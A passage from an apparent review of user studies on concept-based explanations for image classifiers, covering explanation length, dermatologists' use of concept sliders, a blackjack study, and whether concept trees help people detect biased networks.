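| Example images | – | 11.6 s | 60.0% |

For the concept groups, the last column shows how often the concepts a participant marked gave the model's label the highest score. The researchers had selected photographs for which the recorded concepts gave the model's label, so marking the concepts exactly as recorded would have produced 100%. Even with only eight concepts to check, participants missed some or marked absent ones often enough to lower this figure by more than a third. Longer lists took more time without improving predictions, and even the shortest list had little advantage over example images.

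Participants then saw how often explanations of different lengths matched the model and chose the length they preferred. Most chose 8 concepts (28%), 16 (33%) or 32 (21%), and only 6% chose 64. Ramaswamy and colleagues therefore recommend an upper limit of 32. This limit reflects preferences more than performance, because participants were already worse at recognizing concepts with 16 than with 8, and nobody had to work with more than 32. The participants also had little experience with machine learning, and a developer looking for a fault might accept a longer list.

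How existing classifiers compare with this limit depends on what one counts:

| Classifier | What the number counts | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Bird model of Koh and colleagues | concepts weighed for every species | 112 |
| Concept flow model, birds | concepts per species | 109 |
| Label-free model, ImageNet | non-zero weights per class | 25–35 |
| VLG-CBM | non-zero weights per class | 5 |
| *ConceptTree*, brewing coffee | tests on an average path | 5.8 |

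The bird model and the concept flow model exceed the limit several times over. The label-free model is close to the limit for one class, but comparing two classes involves up to 70 weights. VLG-CBM stays well within the limit without losing much accuracy on birds, though some of its concepts may each represent a whole species.

A path in a small tree also fits within the limit, but people who misjudge the concepts could have trouble following it. Suppose a path tests for three concepts that are all present, and a person recognises each with a probability of 0.717, the rate for lists of eight concepts. If the judgements are independent, the person follows the path to the end in 0.717³ = 37% of cases. Missing one concept leads to a different branch, whereas in a linear model the remaining concepts may still produce the right label. People might do better when a tree directs their attention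 to one concept at a time, but Ramaswamy and colleagues tested only linear explanations.

### Studies with dermatologists

Experts can recognise concepts that other people would miss, and they have their own opinion of the case. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) asked 12 clinicians with expertise in dermatology to tell melanoma from seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth, in ten photographs. The clinicians saw the model's label and 22 concepts, such as "plaque" and "scale", each with a slider for changing its value. Half of them also saw saliency maps. The model labelled seven of the ten photographs correctly, and the clinicians' average accuracy was 78.3%. No clinician worked without the model or with only its label, so the study can't show how much the concepts contributed.

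Seven clinicians used the sliders, on 32 of the 120 diagnoses. They agreed with the model's first label in 65.6% of these and in 81.8% of the others. Because 65.6% is close to the model's actual accuracy of 70%, Furby and colleagues take this as evidence that changing concepts helps people adjust their trust to that accuracy. But clinicians may have used the sliders because they already doubted the label. They could also agree with the model about as often as it is right, but in the wrong cases. If seven of ten labels are correct, a clinician who accepts seven might accept four correct ones and all three wrong ones.

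The clinicians' changes generally made the concept values more accurate, but the model's labels did not become more accurate overall. Only 14 of the 93 changes altered the label. In the simulated interventions on X-rays and birds described earlier, replacing detected concepts with recorded ones usually reduced errors. The clinicians, however, chose which concepts to change and by how much, and the model may have given those concepts little weight.

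Furby and colleagues ran a second study in which 104 people, mostly university staff and students, played blackjack with advice from a model. Showing them the concepts, such as the total value of the player's cards, raised the share of correct moves from 84.6% to 91.0% with an accurate model and from 78.1% to 81.4% with a less accurate one. The improvement was significant across both models combined (p = 0.042), although each group had only 13 people. Letting people change the concepts did not significantly improve accuracy further.

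Players who could change the concepts agreed with the model's first recommendation 76.7% of the time, about as often as everyone else. The reported increase in agreement, from 77.1% to 86.7%, counts a move that matches any recommendation the model gave, before or after the player changed the concepts. Players who kept adjusting the sliders had more recommendations to match, and some may have adjusted them until the model recommended the move they wanted.

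A larger medical study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025), found a modest benefit. In it, 76 dermatologists diagnosed 16 magnified images of moles and melanomas. They first saw only the model's diagnosis, then judged the same images again with an explanation that named the characteristics the model had detected and marked where they were. Balanced accuracy, the average of the percentage of melanomas and the percentage of moles diagnosed correctly, rose from 79.9% to 82.7% (p = 0.013). With the explanations, 34 dermatologists improved, 20 did worse and 22 stayed the same.

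Because the explanations always came second, seeing the images again could account for some of the improvement. *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* points to a similar effect in a study where clinicians estimated fetal age in three stages, with explanations only in the last. Their confidence rose from stage to stage, and the paper suggests that repetition alone may have made some of them more confident. In the melanoma study, a group that judged the images twice without explanations would have shown how much repetition contributes. The explanations also combined named characteristics with marked regions, so the names alone may have had a smaller effect.

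### Can people find a faulty network?

These studies asked people to judge single cases. Someone deciding whether to use a network has to judge its general behaviour, for example whether its predictions depend on patients' sex or on a hospital's logo in the corner of an X-ray. None of the studies described here tested whether people detect a biased or faulty network more often with a concept tree than without one, although supporters of concept trees often suggest that the trees can reveal such faults.

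The closest evidence comes from linear models. In an experiment by Yuksekgonul and colleagues, volunteers improved a classifier by deleting concepts that seemed irrelevant to a class. This shows that people can use concept weights to repair a model when asked, but the volunteers did not have to decide whether the model was faulty. Furby and colleagues mention two studies that compared kinds of explanation for discovering bias or predicting a model's labels, and report that concept explanations underperformed.

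*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) suggests that the result would depend on how visible the fault is. In that study, people followed wrong answers less often when the explanation made the mistake more obvious, for example by highlighting in blue where the AI's route went over a wall. A tree path from "hospital logo present" to "pneumonia" would be similarly obvious, but the tree can only contain such a path if it has a detector for logos.

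A direct test would show people a mixture of biased and sound networks, give concept trees to only some of the people, and record which networks each person rejects. It would have to count the sound networks rejected as well as the biased ones. Suppose people with trees rejected eight of ten biased networks and six of ten sound ones, while people without trees rejected five of the biased networks and one of the sound ones. The trees would have helped people catch more biased networks but made them worse at telling biased networks from sound ones. The test should also include biases that no concept in the tree describes, because an auditor can't know in advance whether the list of concepts covers the fault.
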